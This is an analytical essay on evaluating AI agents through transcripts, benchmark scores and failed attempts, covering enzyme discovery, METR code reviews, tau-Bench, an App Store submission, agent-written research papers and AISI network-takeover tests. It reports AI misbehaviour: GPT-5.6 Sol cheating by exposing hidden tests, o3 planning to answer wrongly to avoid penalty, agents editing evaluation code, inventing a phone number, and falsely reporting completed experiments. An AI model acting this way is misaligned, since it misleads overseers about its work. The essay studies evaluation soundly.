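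The log is even less useful for testing the theory that humans directed the agents, because that direction would have come before the agents started. elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* reports the strongest form of this theory, Mestre's suspicion that the scientists already knew of the sequences and gave the agents preprocessed data that would lead to them. He offers no direct evidence, and his theory is unlikely if the search really began with 1.9 billion clusters. A milder version, that the scientists guided the search, is hard to dispute because they chose the type of enzyme, supplied five examples and asked for partner genes. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein notes that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and told CNN that agents are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

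In November, Omics! Omics!'s *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (2026), written by an employee of the biotechnology company Ginkgo, reported that colleagues there had tested the predicted enzymes in the laboratory, at a catalogue price of about $14,000, and found that several work as reverse transcriptases. This reduces the concern that the agents had misidentified the enzymes. It doesn't help determine whether a leak or human direction explains the success, because Mestre himself says that his enzymes and Claude's are the same.

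On the present evidence, the leak seems unlikely but can't be ruled out, and the milder form of human direction seems to have played a part. This supports the claim that Claude agents, told by experts what sort of thing to look for, picked out of an enormous database a pattern that specialists find interesting and that the instructions had not described. That claim is narrower than "Claude discovered a novel enzyme system." Readers can't check the phrase "only high-level direction" without the exact prompts, which The Irish Times notes that Anthropic's scientists did not describe. If the prompts mention repeats or the particular family of viruses, even the narrower claim is doubtful.

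Testing for a leak is harder. Anthropic could let an outside auditor check the training data for Mestre's drafts. Mestre could also pick details from the drafts that he has never published and see whether Claude Mythos 5, the model that ran the search, can supply them when someone else asks. A correct answer would be nearly conclusive evidence of a leak, but a wrong one would prove little, because models can't reliably repeat everything they have been trained on. Someone could also repeat the search with another company's model that never had access to his conversations. That model's training would have to have ended before 23 September 2026, because any later model could have been trained on Anthropic's announcement.

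## What transcripts show that average scores hide

Reading transcripts can also change how we interpret a benchmark score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that people who rely on a benchmark usually infer three things from a high score: that it reflects a real capability, that the capability will be useful in real work, and that the agent is safe to deploy. A pass-or-fail mark leaves out what the agent did along the way, so it can't show whether any of these inferences holds. An agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a branch of the project.

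### Code that passes its tests but isn't finished

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 examined what passing tests shows about an AI agent's software work. It used 18 tasks from two of the open-source projects in METR's trial of experienced developers. One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per task, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task, and METR graded the results with tests that the original developers had written and the agent could not see. The agent passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

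METR then picked one run per task at random and reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand to see whether the project could accept the code without substantial extra work. None met that standard, and each had at least three of the five kinds of problem the reviewers looked for.

| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
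| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the two columns are similar. The automatic tests measured whether the code did its main job, so a pass gave little indication of whether the rest of the work was done. The passing submissions were still useful, since METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to finish one, roughly a third of the time the average task had originally taken. METR thinks this helps explain why developers in its trial were slower with AI even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour.

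The sample is small. Zero out of 15 is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to 22%, and zero out of the four passing submissions with a rate of up to 60%. A later METR study that Kirgis and colleagues cite is probably a better guide to the size of the gap. It found that maintainers would reject about half of passing SWE-bench solutions. The reviewers in the 18-task study were not the projects' own developers, and both projects have stricter standards than many others. METR used a basic scaffold and does not claim that its results show the best Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do. A reminder to write documentation might have fixed some of the faults.

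### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A score can hide whether an agent cheated, as well as whether it finished the job. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of agent (METR, 2026). Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

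METR's estimate of the 50% horizon depends almost entirely on what it does with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. The same runs could therefore make Sol look ordinary or far ahead of every other model.

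Each treatment depends on an assumption about how Sol would have done without cheating. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it would have failed, which is unfair if it could have solved the task but found cheating quicker. Counting them as successes assumes it would have solved every task it cheated on. Discarding them works only if Sol was as likely to cheat on tasks it could do as on tasks it couldn't. Discarding them also left METR without data for several of the long tasks, which matter most when estimating a long horizon. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

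An evaluator with only the automatic grades would have arrived at an estimate near the highest figure. The transcripts give good reason to reject that figure, but they can't be used to work out the right one, because they don't show how Sol would have done without cheating on the tasks where it cheated. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would help, and clearer instructions might too, since METR believes the wording of prompts affects how often models cheat.

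METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which are weaker evidence than a successful measurement would have been. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a success that depends on a loophole may disappear when the environment changes. This is a good reason not to count such a success as evidence that Sol can do weeks of software engineering, even if finding the hidden answer took skill. The cheating is direct evidence, though, that Sol can find its way around restrictions.

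### Scores that are too low

Transcripts can also show that an agent is better than its score. According to Kirgis and colleagues, errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. Some of these errors are the agent's fault, but others come from the setup. The research group Transluce improved performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing software packages that the scaffold lacked. On the benchmark CORE-Bench, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, so it underestimated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%.

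An agent may also fail because it refuses the task or stops trying. The UK AI Security Institute found models doing both on a cybersecurity evaluation, where the score didn't distinguish refusing or giving up from lacking the ability. Apollo Research found that OpenAI's o3 planned in its reasoning to answer science questions incorrectly because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

Low token limits also reduce scores. One analysis of simulated cyberattacks found that performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens (word fragments) an agent used, up to 50 million, so each tenfold increase improved performance by about the same amount. If an evaluator stops such an agent after one million tokens, the score partly reflects that limit, and the transcripts will show whether the agent was still making progress when the run ended.

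Kirgis and colleagues' most detailed example is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra. An agent helps a customer, played by another language model, by looking up bookings and making changes while following the airline's written policy. The usual measure is the share of tasks that an agent would complete in all five of five attempts. Across 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the average was 20.8%.

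Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that nearly every agent failed and that more capable agents failed relatively more often, which is a sign that the task is faulty. After reading the transcripts, they judged 25 of the benchmark's 50 tasks to be faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy, so an agent could fail by following its instructions. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had database or grading errors, such as an upgrade tool that changed the price of a booking without changing the cabin. Removing all 25 raised the average score to 40.0%.

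The evidence that the removed tasks were faulty is that Kirgis and colleagues checked each one by hand. The higher average is not evidence, because removing tasks that agents fail raises any average. A team at Amazon had also reviewed the benchmark separately and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The faulty tasks appear to have been close to impossible to pass reliably. An average of 20.8% on all 50 tasks equals 10.4 tasks, and 40% on the 25 that remained equals 10, which leaves 0.4 of a task for the faulty 25.

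The corrected score could still overstate how well an agent performs. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but a difference that large would matter to an airline whose customers argue, and it didn't show in the average scores.

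### An iPhone app in the App Store

A benchmark that scored only outcomes could have overrated or underrated the agent in Kapoor and colleagues' iPhone app experiment. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a scaffold for long-running tasks, with mostly default settings. They gave the agent full control of a virtual Mac, along with Apple Developer, GitHub and Gmail accounts. They kept the app simple because they mainly wanted to test whether the agent could get through Apple's submission process, which involves security certificates, a public privacy policy, compliance forms and review by Apple's staff.

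The agent needed about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later, and it went live in the App Store.

People stepped in five times during the run, four times for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Apple prevents software from clicking through sensitive prompts, such as those for two-factor authentication, and requires a person to approve the release. The scaffold also crashed once and needed a restart. In an unattended benchmark, an obstacle like these could have ended the attempt, which would then have counted as a failure.

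The fifth intervention was the avoidable one. The agent had lost track of its Apple login details, and a team member suggested reusing them. The agent then found an access key stored on the virtual Mac and used it to resume checking the app's status without logging in again. Kapoor and colleagues call the lapse a failure of memory management, since the agent knew how to use the credentials once it had found them.

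The researchers found a worse lapse only when they later reviewed the logs. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent entered one reserved for fiction instead of asking for a real one. They suspect that counting unnecessary requests for help encouraged the agent to make up the number. Apple approved the app anyway, but its approval was not a strict test of quality, because the app has a sound switch that does nothing and its store page had a badly formatted screenshot.

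The total cost of about $1,000 is also misleading. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through the wait, the agent began unprompted to hand the checks to subagents and keep shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Someone who saw only the total might think publishing apps this way was too expensive to do often.

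The experiment supports the claim that Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw can get a simple app into the App Store with one avoidable intervention, when the machine and accounts are prepared and a person is available for the steps that software can't do. It doesn't show how often the agent would succeed or whether it can make a good app. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the experiment also doesn't show how the agent would respond to a rejection.

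This was enough to justify a warning. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's product security team about the experiment four weeks before publication, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps. A spammer doesn't need a high success rate. If Apple accepted only one app in ten, each published app would cost about $250 to build and submit, plus a small share of the initial setup cost. Apple could start preparing without a measured success rate, though it would need one to predict how much spam it would get.

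### Would better benchmarks be enough?

Kirgis and colleagues accept that a perfectly designed benchmark would not need log analysis, but they doubt that anyone can design one for long, open tasks, because agents keep finding shortcuts that nobody foresaw. For example, agents have edited evaluation code so that it reported success whatever they had done. Kapoor and colleagues add that many flaws become apparent only when a more capable model exploits them. The designers then have to release a corrected version and rerun the older models on it, or the new scores won't be comparable with the old ones.

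The objection partly applies to τ-Bench, where a careful designer could have noticed before any agent ran that some official answers broke the airline's policy. It applies much less to the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, where the problem came from the model's behavior. In both cases, evaluators still had to read transcripts to learn which tasks needed fixing.

A more serious objection is that people can't read that many transcripts, so they hand the work to language models. An AI judge can misread a transcript just as an automatic grader can misjudge an answer, so someone has to evaluate the judge. Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find the faulty τ-Bench tasks, and compared the results with their own manual list of 25.

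| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Flags that matched the manual list | Share of the 25 faulty tasks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The AI judges missed very little but raised many false alarms. GPT-5 flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks, so deleting everything it flagged would have discarded nearly half of the sound ones. Both judges would have been useful as a first pass, with people checking each flag. The manual list is open to dispute too, since the Amazon team disagreed with it on nine tasks.

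AI judges look better in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which used one to sort failed runs by cause. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs and checked the judge against human experts on 40 of them. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.84 between the AI judge and the human labels, but only 0.61 between the human annotators. The higher figure doesn't prove that the AI judge reads runs better than people do, because the right label is often unclear when experts disagree that much about why a run failed. Forty runs are also a small check for a judge that will label so many more.

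Kirgis and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that an imperfect judge can still be useful. Looking for one specified behaviour in a limited passage is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent may be a competent reader. They also argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than the extra runs the same money would buy.

How accurate the judge has to be depends on the claim. If an evaluator wants to know whether a coding agent ever deleted a database, a person can check the few cases the judge flags, and the main danger is that the judge misses one. If she wants to know how often agents cheat, false alarms will also distort the answer. She also needs to know which runs the cheating happened in, because cheating that occurs almost entirely in failed runs has not inflated the score much.

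### What readers of transcripts can still miss

People don't usually read long transcripts in full. Carlini's agents produced 140 million tokens of output while writing the C compiler. If a token is about three quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 7,000 hours to read it all, or three and a half years of full-time work. Kapoor and colleagues concede that they may have missed other notable behaviour even in their much smaller app experiment, and they have released the logs so that other people can look. Reading a transcript can show that an agent did something wrong, such as inventing a phone number, more conclusively than it can show that nothing went wrong.

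A few runs are too few to rank systems, however closely researchers read the transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers who can afford it report success rates at a given budget alongside the best result. That would help with comparisons, but it requires the repeated runs that make long evaluations expensive.

Readers who agree about everything in a transcript can still disagree about whether the project succeeded, as they did over Carlini's compiler. Kapoor and colleagues blame the lack of a clear statement of what the project was meant to measure. This is a little harsh, because Carlini did state his aim and listed the compiler's faults. But his specification described something closer to a product. It called for an optimising compiler that was compatible with GCC and depended on no other software. The compiler fell short of this because its assembler and linker, which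 perform the last steps in making a program that runs, were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's versions for his demonstration.

The compiler passed 99% of most of the standard test suites. Carlini's question was closer to how long the agents could keep making progress, and we can learn more about that from his account of the work than from the score or the complaint about "hello world". Near the end, new features often broke working parts of the compiler, so he added automatic checks to stop the agents from submitting such changes. He then tried hard to get several of the remaining faults fixed, with only partial success, and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of Opus 4.6's abilities.

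## What failed attempts show

Carlini concluded from failed attempts to fix his compiler's remaining faults that it had nearly reached the limit of Opus 4.6's abilities. A claim that a model can't do something is harder to support than a claim that it can, which one real success can settle. One failure shows only that the system failed that time, and another attempt, a better prompt or a larger budget might have changed the result.

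The third premise rules out copying and human help as explanations for a success. Someone arguing from a failure has to reverse it and rule out causes other than the system's own limits, such as a broken tool, too little money or an unfair grader. Many of these are forms of under-elicitation, which means the evaluator didn't do enough to bring out the model's best performance. Kirgis and colleagues had to deal with nearly all of these problems when they tested whether agents can do open-ended AI research.

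### Two research questions with unpublished answers

In what they call a shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers or recall them from training. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets, and later graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

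The first question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The second was how to build an alarm that warns users when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the new data differ from the old. The alarm had to work without access to the correct answers, and it could not go off for harmless changes in the data.

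Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the scaffold from the iPhone app experiment. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, a separate budget for specialised processors, and open internet access. The team added the sixth day because the agents' own AI reviewer still rated both drafts a "weak reject". People also patched a bug in the scaffold and asked the agents to rewrite their papers to be more readable.

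David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute rejected the personality paper, scoring it 2 out of 6, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto rejected the alarm paper, scoring it 1. A borderline acceptance required a 4. Africa called the personality paper's methodological choices "bizarre". Nguyen objected most to the alarm paper's central inference, in which the agent concluded that no signal from inside the model could work because the few it had tried did not. He called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

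The engineering went much better. Without human help, the agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted what would go wrong expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Africa and Nguyen also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Africa thought one side result was significant: a model trained on the style of harmful answers had not become harmful more generally.

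After reading the logs, Kirgis and colleagues blamed five faults.

| Fault | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement about what is publishable | Dropped their best ideas after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data |
| Uncreative responses to criticism | Answered serious objections with caveats and narrower claims |
| Failure to backtrack | Never started again from scratch, although they could hand the problem to a subagent with a clean memory |
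| Poor sense of resources | Left more than half of the model budget unspent |
| Drifting from instructions | Exceeded the nine-page limit, and in one run never used the paid review available to them |

The team then gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, with the same time and model budget. The model also ran experiments that were too small and produced no new contribution. The published reviews by the original authors cover only the two Opus papers, so the assessment of this third run is the team's own.

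### What two rejections prove by counting

The 95% upper bound on a system's success rate p is the highest value at which n independent failures in a row, which have probability (1 − p)^n, would still happen 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 78% for two runs and 63% for three. An agent that writes an acceptable paper three times out of four would still fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. (The bound is one-sided. A two-sided interval, like the one for METR's 15 code submissions, would reach 84% for two runs.)

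The bound falls below 10% only after 29 straight failures, and below 1% only after 299. Twenty-nine runs could cost $87,000 in model use, and experts would have to grade all 29 papers. No number of failures brings the bound to zero, so counting failures can never establish that a system is unable to do something.

Even the 78% bound holds only if the two questions, which the team chose, are a fair sample of research questions. Opus 4.8 had one attempt at each question in the final setup, so the bound for either question alone is 95%.

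Two failures count against a very optimistic forecast. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators estimated the chance that the agent would write a paper its graders would accept. One said 95%. If each paper independently had that chance, both would be rejected about once in 400 tries. At the median estimate of 30%, both would be rejected 49% of the time, so a collaborator near the median who knew only that both papers had failed would have little reason to change her estimate.

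### What the reviews and transcripts add

A low score is stronger evidence of inability than a narrow failure is. If the agent's papers scored 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of one point, fewer than 1% would score 4 or more. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 5% would. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured the spread, and research agents' results can vary a great deal, as they did in ResearchGym. But if both papers had scored 3, an acceptance on the next attempt would hardly have been surprising.

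Bad luck is also a less likely explanation, because the logs show that the problems began early and lasted. The agent working on personality traits had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when its first method gave some basic positive results. The other agent considered six approaches, discarded them all within 14 hours, and never tried a new kind of solution, though more than 100 hours remained. An unlucky experiment on the last day would be a much weaker reason to expect the next run to fail.

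The unspent money is evidence against the explanation that the agents failed for lack of resources. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the two runs used only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets. A one-day extension was a small test of the same explanation. The agent on the personality question spent nine hours of it testing a new method on three processors, but the method failed decisively and the paper still got a 2. More time might still help an agent that used it differently, since the original authors had spent months on their papers.

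Opus 4.8 spent too little and settled too early, but GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Sol spent most of the money moving between hypotheses before it began to test one on a larger scale. "Poor resource awareness" is broad enough to cover both mistakes, though they are opposites. A shortage of money could also explain Sol's failure, but not Opus 4.8's. Sol did improve on the earlier runs in one way, by finding and using a dataset with a real change in it, whereas the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

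### Was the setup to blame?

Kirgis and colleagues had already seen one model fail because of the setup. In an early pilot, GPT-5.3 Codex couldn't use OpenClaw effectively, so they switched to Opus 4.8. They first ran Opus 4.8 with reasoning turned off, and the papers were so poor that they didn't send them to the authors. Turning reasoning up to "extra-high" clearly improved the work, but the papers still had faults. The highest setting might have helped more, but it often made the agents time out.

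The main runs also had a technical problem. OpenClaw handled Opus 4.8's reasoning incorrectly, which crashed the session, and the team's repair restarted the agent with a short summary of the error. This happened 14 times on the alarm question and five times on the personality question, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that it mattered, because the two runs had similar faults and produced papers of similar quality. That comparison is weak evidence, because the run with more resets got the lower score and the questions were different. An agent that keeps losing context might well forget its instructions, which is one of the five faults.

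The limit on likelihood ratios applies to failures as well. If there is a 30% chance that the setup would make even a capable agent fail, then an incapable agent is at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as likely to fail as a capable one. Someone who starts with even odds should be no more than about 77% confident after a failure that the agent is incapable. If the setup fails in the same way every time, repeating the run won't raise that limit.

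Switching to Codex was a sensible check, because a run in a different setup can help show whether the original setup caused a failure. It makes the OpenClaw bug unlikely to explain all of the failures. But the team gave Sol nearly all of the same instructions and spent less time adapting the scaffold to it. Those instructions could also be a cause. They required a paper and didn't allow the agent to report that it had nothing worth publishing, which Kirgis and colleagues concede may have pushed the agent working on the alarm question towards its negative result.

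The iPhone app experiment is some evidence that the OpenClaw scaffold can support a long task, since Opus 4.6, an older model, published an app in a similar setup. But research may need things from a scaffold that app development doesn't, a point a reader made in a comment on Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), the essay that announced the study. Budgeting time, keeping hold of a long-term goal and deciding when work is good enough may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. Three of the 12 collaborators had said in advance that a better scaffold would fix the kind of failure they expected, eight said it might, and one said it wouldn't. After the pilots, the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, but the model made sweeping changes based on single examples.

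The study could not include Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5. Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, so its failure would have shown little about what the underlying model could do. For general-purpose scaffolds, the study therefore supports a conclusion about Opus 4.8 and a weaker one about GPT-5.6 Sol, but not one about AI agents in general.

### Graders and evaluators with a stake in the result

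Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa remarked that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave this out of a real review. A reviewer who had never seen his paper could not have made that complaint. Both men are also coauthors of the study, and Stephan Rabanser, a member of its core team, helped write the human paper on the alarm question.

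Bias could easily turn a 3 into a 2, but it is a less convincing explanation for Nguyen's 1, because his reasons are specific. He noted that the agent's alarm scored 0.76 on synthetic data but only 0.60 on real data, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance. He also asked why the agent had written its own version of a rival method when the original code was public. The agent's AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, independently made his central point, that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage".

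The AI reviewer's agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the reviewer never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues admit that it may reject everything. The study included no paper that deserved to pass, so nobody knows whether the reviewer would have accepted one. A fairer test would mix the agents' papers with human papers on the same questions and give them all to specialists who don't know which is which. If the specialists accepted the human papers and rejected the agents', both doubts would largely disappear.

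The core team had a stake too. Its members say they are known for thinking that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence soon, and agents that can't do AI research would fit that view. Kirgis and colleagues don't believe anyone can run an unbiased study of this kind. To reduce bias, they propose stating the team's views, recruiting people with different ones, collecting predictions before the results are in, and publishing the logs. Kapoor and Narayanan also want "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future.

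The predictions help to show that the team reported findings it had not expected. Most of the collaborators expected the agents to cherry-pick results, but the team reported that the agents had not done so, and that the engineering had gone better than expected. Sceptics looking only for confirmation might have left both findings out. However, the team's diagnosis of the failure matched what seven of the 12 had predicted, a lack of creativity or judgement. Like Romanes, who found sympathy in his ants, a reader who expects poor judgement will probably find some in a log covering six days of work.

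The published logs help only with the personality question. The team withheld the detailed logs for the alarms question, the one GPT-5.6 Sol attempted, because the human paper on alarms was not yet public when the study came out.

The coauthors disagree about why the attempt failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, some faulty reasoning, and some "epistemic lock-in", in which an agent can't let go of an early conclusion. The cause matters because it affects whether the failure shows a limit in the model or a problem that a better scaffold could fix. An evaluator could test for lock-in by giving a new agent the failed results and the remaining budget, but not the old agent's plans. If the new agent did much better, lock-in would be the likely cause, and a scaffold that forced regular fresh starts might fix it. If it did no better, the case for a limit in the model would be stronger.

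### From "early evidence" to "proved"

The paper's title is a question about whether agents can do open-ended AI research, and its subtitle is "early evidence from two case studies". The essay has the same subtitle, but its headline says agents "can't yet". Its text is more cautious and describes the findings as tentative. News reports went further. The headline of Infobae's *Un estudio demostró que la IA no está lista para reemplazar a los científicos* (2026) says the study proved that AI is not ready to replace scientists, although the study covered only two questions about machine learning.

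The paper's wording is the most defensible. Nguyen objects to the alarm paper on the grounds that a few failures don't show that nothing could work. The same objection applies to anyone who treats two rejections as proof that something can't be done.

If "can't" means "never does", there is also a possible counterexample. In 2025 ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted a paper by an AI system called Zochi for its main proceedings. Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the replies to reviewers. They also distrust conference reviewing. NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Because reviewing is this unreliable, one acceptance is weak evidence of ability, and a rejection is also weaker evidence of inability. Africa and Nguyen's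 verdicts deserve more trust than most because the two had spent months on the same questions.

The evidence does support the claim that Opus 4.8, given a general-purpose scaffold, a few days and a few thousand dollars, will usually fail to answer questions like these to the standard of a top conference. The reviews and logs are the basis for "usually", since the count alone is consistent with a success rate of 78%.

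### Evidence from later models

Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the study with more papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested all three, along with newer models, on a related task. They asked scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, to propose 15 follow-ups to their own papers and to list what a successful one would need. Nine agents attempted each follow-up with no time limit. All but one ran in their developers' own scaffolds, and the team relaunched agents up to five times if they stopped too soon.

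None of the 135 submissions met every condition. For 135 failures, the formula gives an upper bound of 2.2% on the success rate, but the failures came from nine agents. Each agent, including GPT-6 Astra, failed 15 times, so the bound for any one of them is 18%.

The standard was also strict, since a single missing item failed a submission. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked a required file or record, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, while only 83 fell short of the scientific targets. Nobody had yet carried out these follow-ups, so it was unknown whether a competent human scientist would have met every condition. GPT-6 Astra graded every submission, including its own, and received the highest marks.

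The transcripts are more informative than the score of zero. Members of the team read 64 of them and found that the agents had accepted weak checks of their own work in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that its experiments were complete, but based it on a list that already omitted some of them. The program reported 41 of 41 finished, although four planned experiments had never run. In 34 transcripts, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of fixing it, much as Opus 4.8 had answered criticism with caveats. Because this behavior recurred with another team and other scaffolds, it is harder to blame on OpenClaw or a six-day limit. An agent's longer runs also scored no better than its shorter ones.

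One of the more favourable findings about Opus 4.8 did not hold in another study. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresented results in its final papers, but Lee and colleagues' grader found false claims of completed work in nine of its 15. Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its subagents, and it caught five invented or misreported results that way, so the instructions may explain the difference. Results for GPT-5.6 Sol also differed between studies. METR had often caught it cheating, but in Kirgis and colleagues' rerun it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding.

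Newer models also came closer to succeeding. Opus 4.8 met about 60% of the items on the scientists' lists, and GPT-6 Astra met about 84%. Eleven of Astra's 15 submissions passed every check for honesty, while none of Opus 4.8's did. On four of the 15 problems, Astra met at least 90% of the conditions for scientific success. An agent that close may meet the standard on another attempt or with a slightly better scaffold, so its failures are much weaker evidence of inability than a score of 1 out of 6.

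Originality seems to be improving more slowly, or at least remains the common complaint. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers rated five agent-written papers high on correctness and low on novelty, and neither clearly recommended any of them for a main conference. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which ran for 12 weeks in 35 laboratories. People chose the topics and budgets, while 936 agents, about two thirds of them running on Claude models, wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

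According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026), the agents produced rigorous research, but it was less novel than human work and they still needed human guidance. Kirgis and colleagues' two papers were also weak on novelty, and this sample is hundreds of times larger. But the phrase "few new ideas" in Maier's title implies that the agents had some, so they can probably produce new ideas, though at a low rate.

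## Demonstrating a dangerous capability

Even a demonstration too weak to justify relying on an AI system may justify guarding against it. When people overrate an AI scientist, they mostly waste money. If they underrate a model that can break into computer networks, the people who run those networks won't prepare for it, and the harm could be far greater.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether AI models could take over such a network by themselves. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's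 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Complete takeovers | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

Any one of the three successes would have been enough to show that the model can complete the attack, because an incapable system would almost never get through all 32 steps by luck. Selective reporting is also not much of a concern, since AISI doesn't sell the model and published the failures along with the successes. AISI also stated that, in these tests, it told the model to attack and gave it access to the network.

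The success rate is much less certain, but a patient attacker may not care. Even at 7%, ten independent attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one takeover.

The increase from three successes to six is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the nine successes in 20 attempts were split at random between the two checkpoints, the split would be at least this uneven about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes out of ten for the difference to be significant. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

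The newer checkpoint is probably better, but most of the evidence comes from other tests. It completed AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, while the later one, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months.

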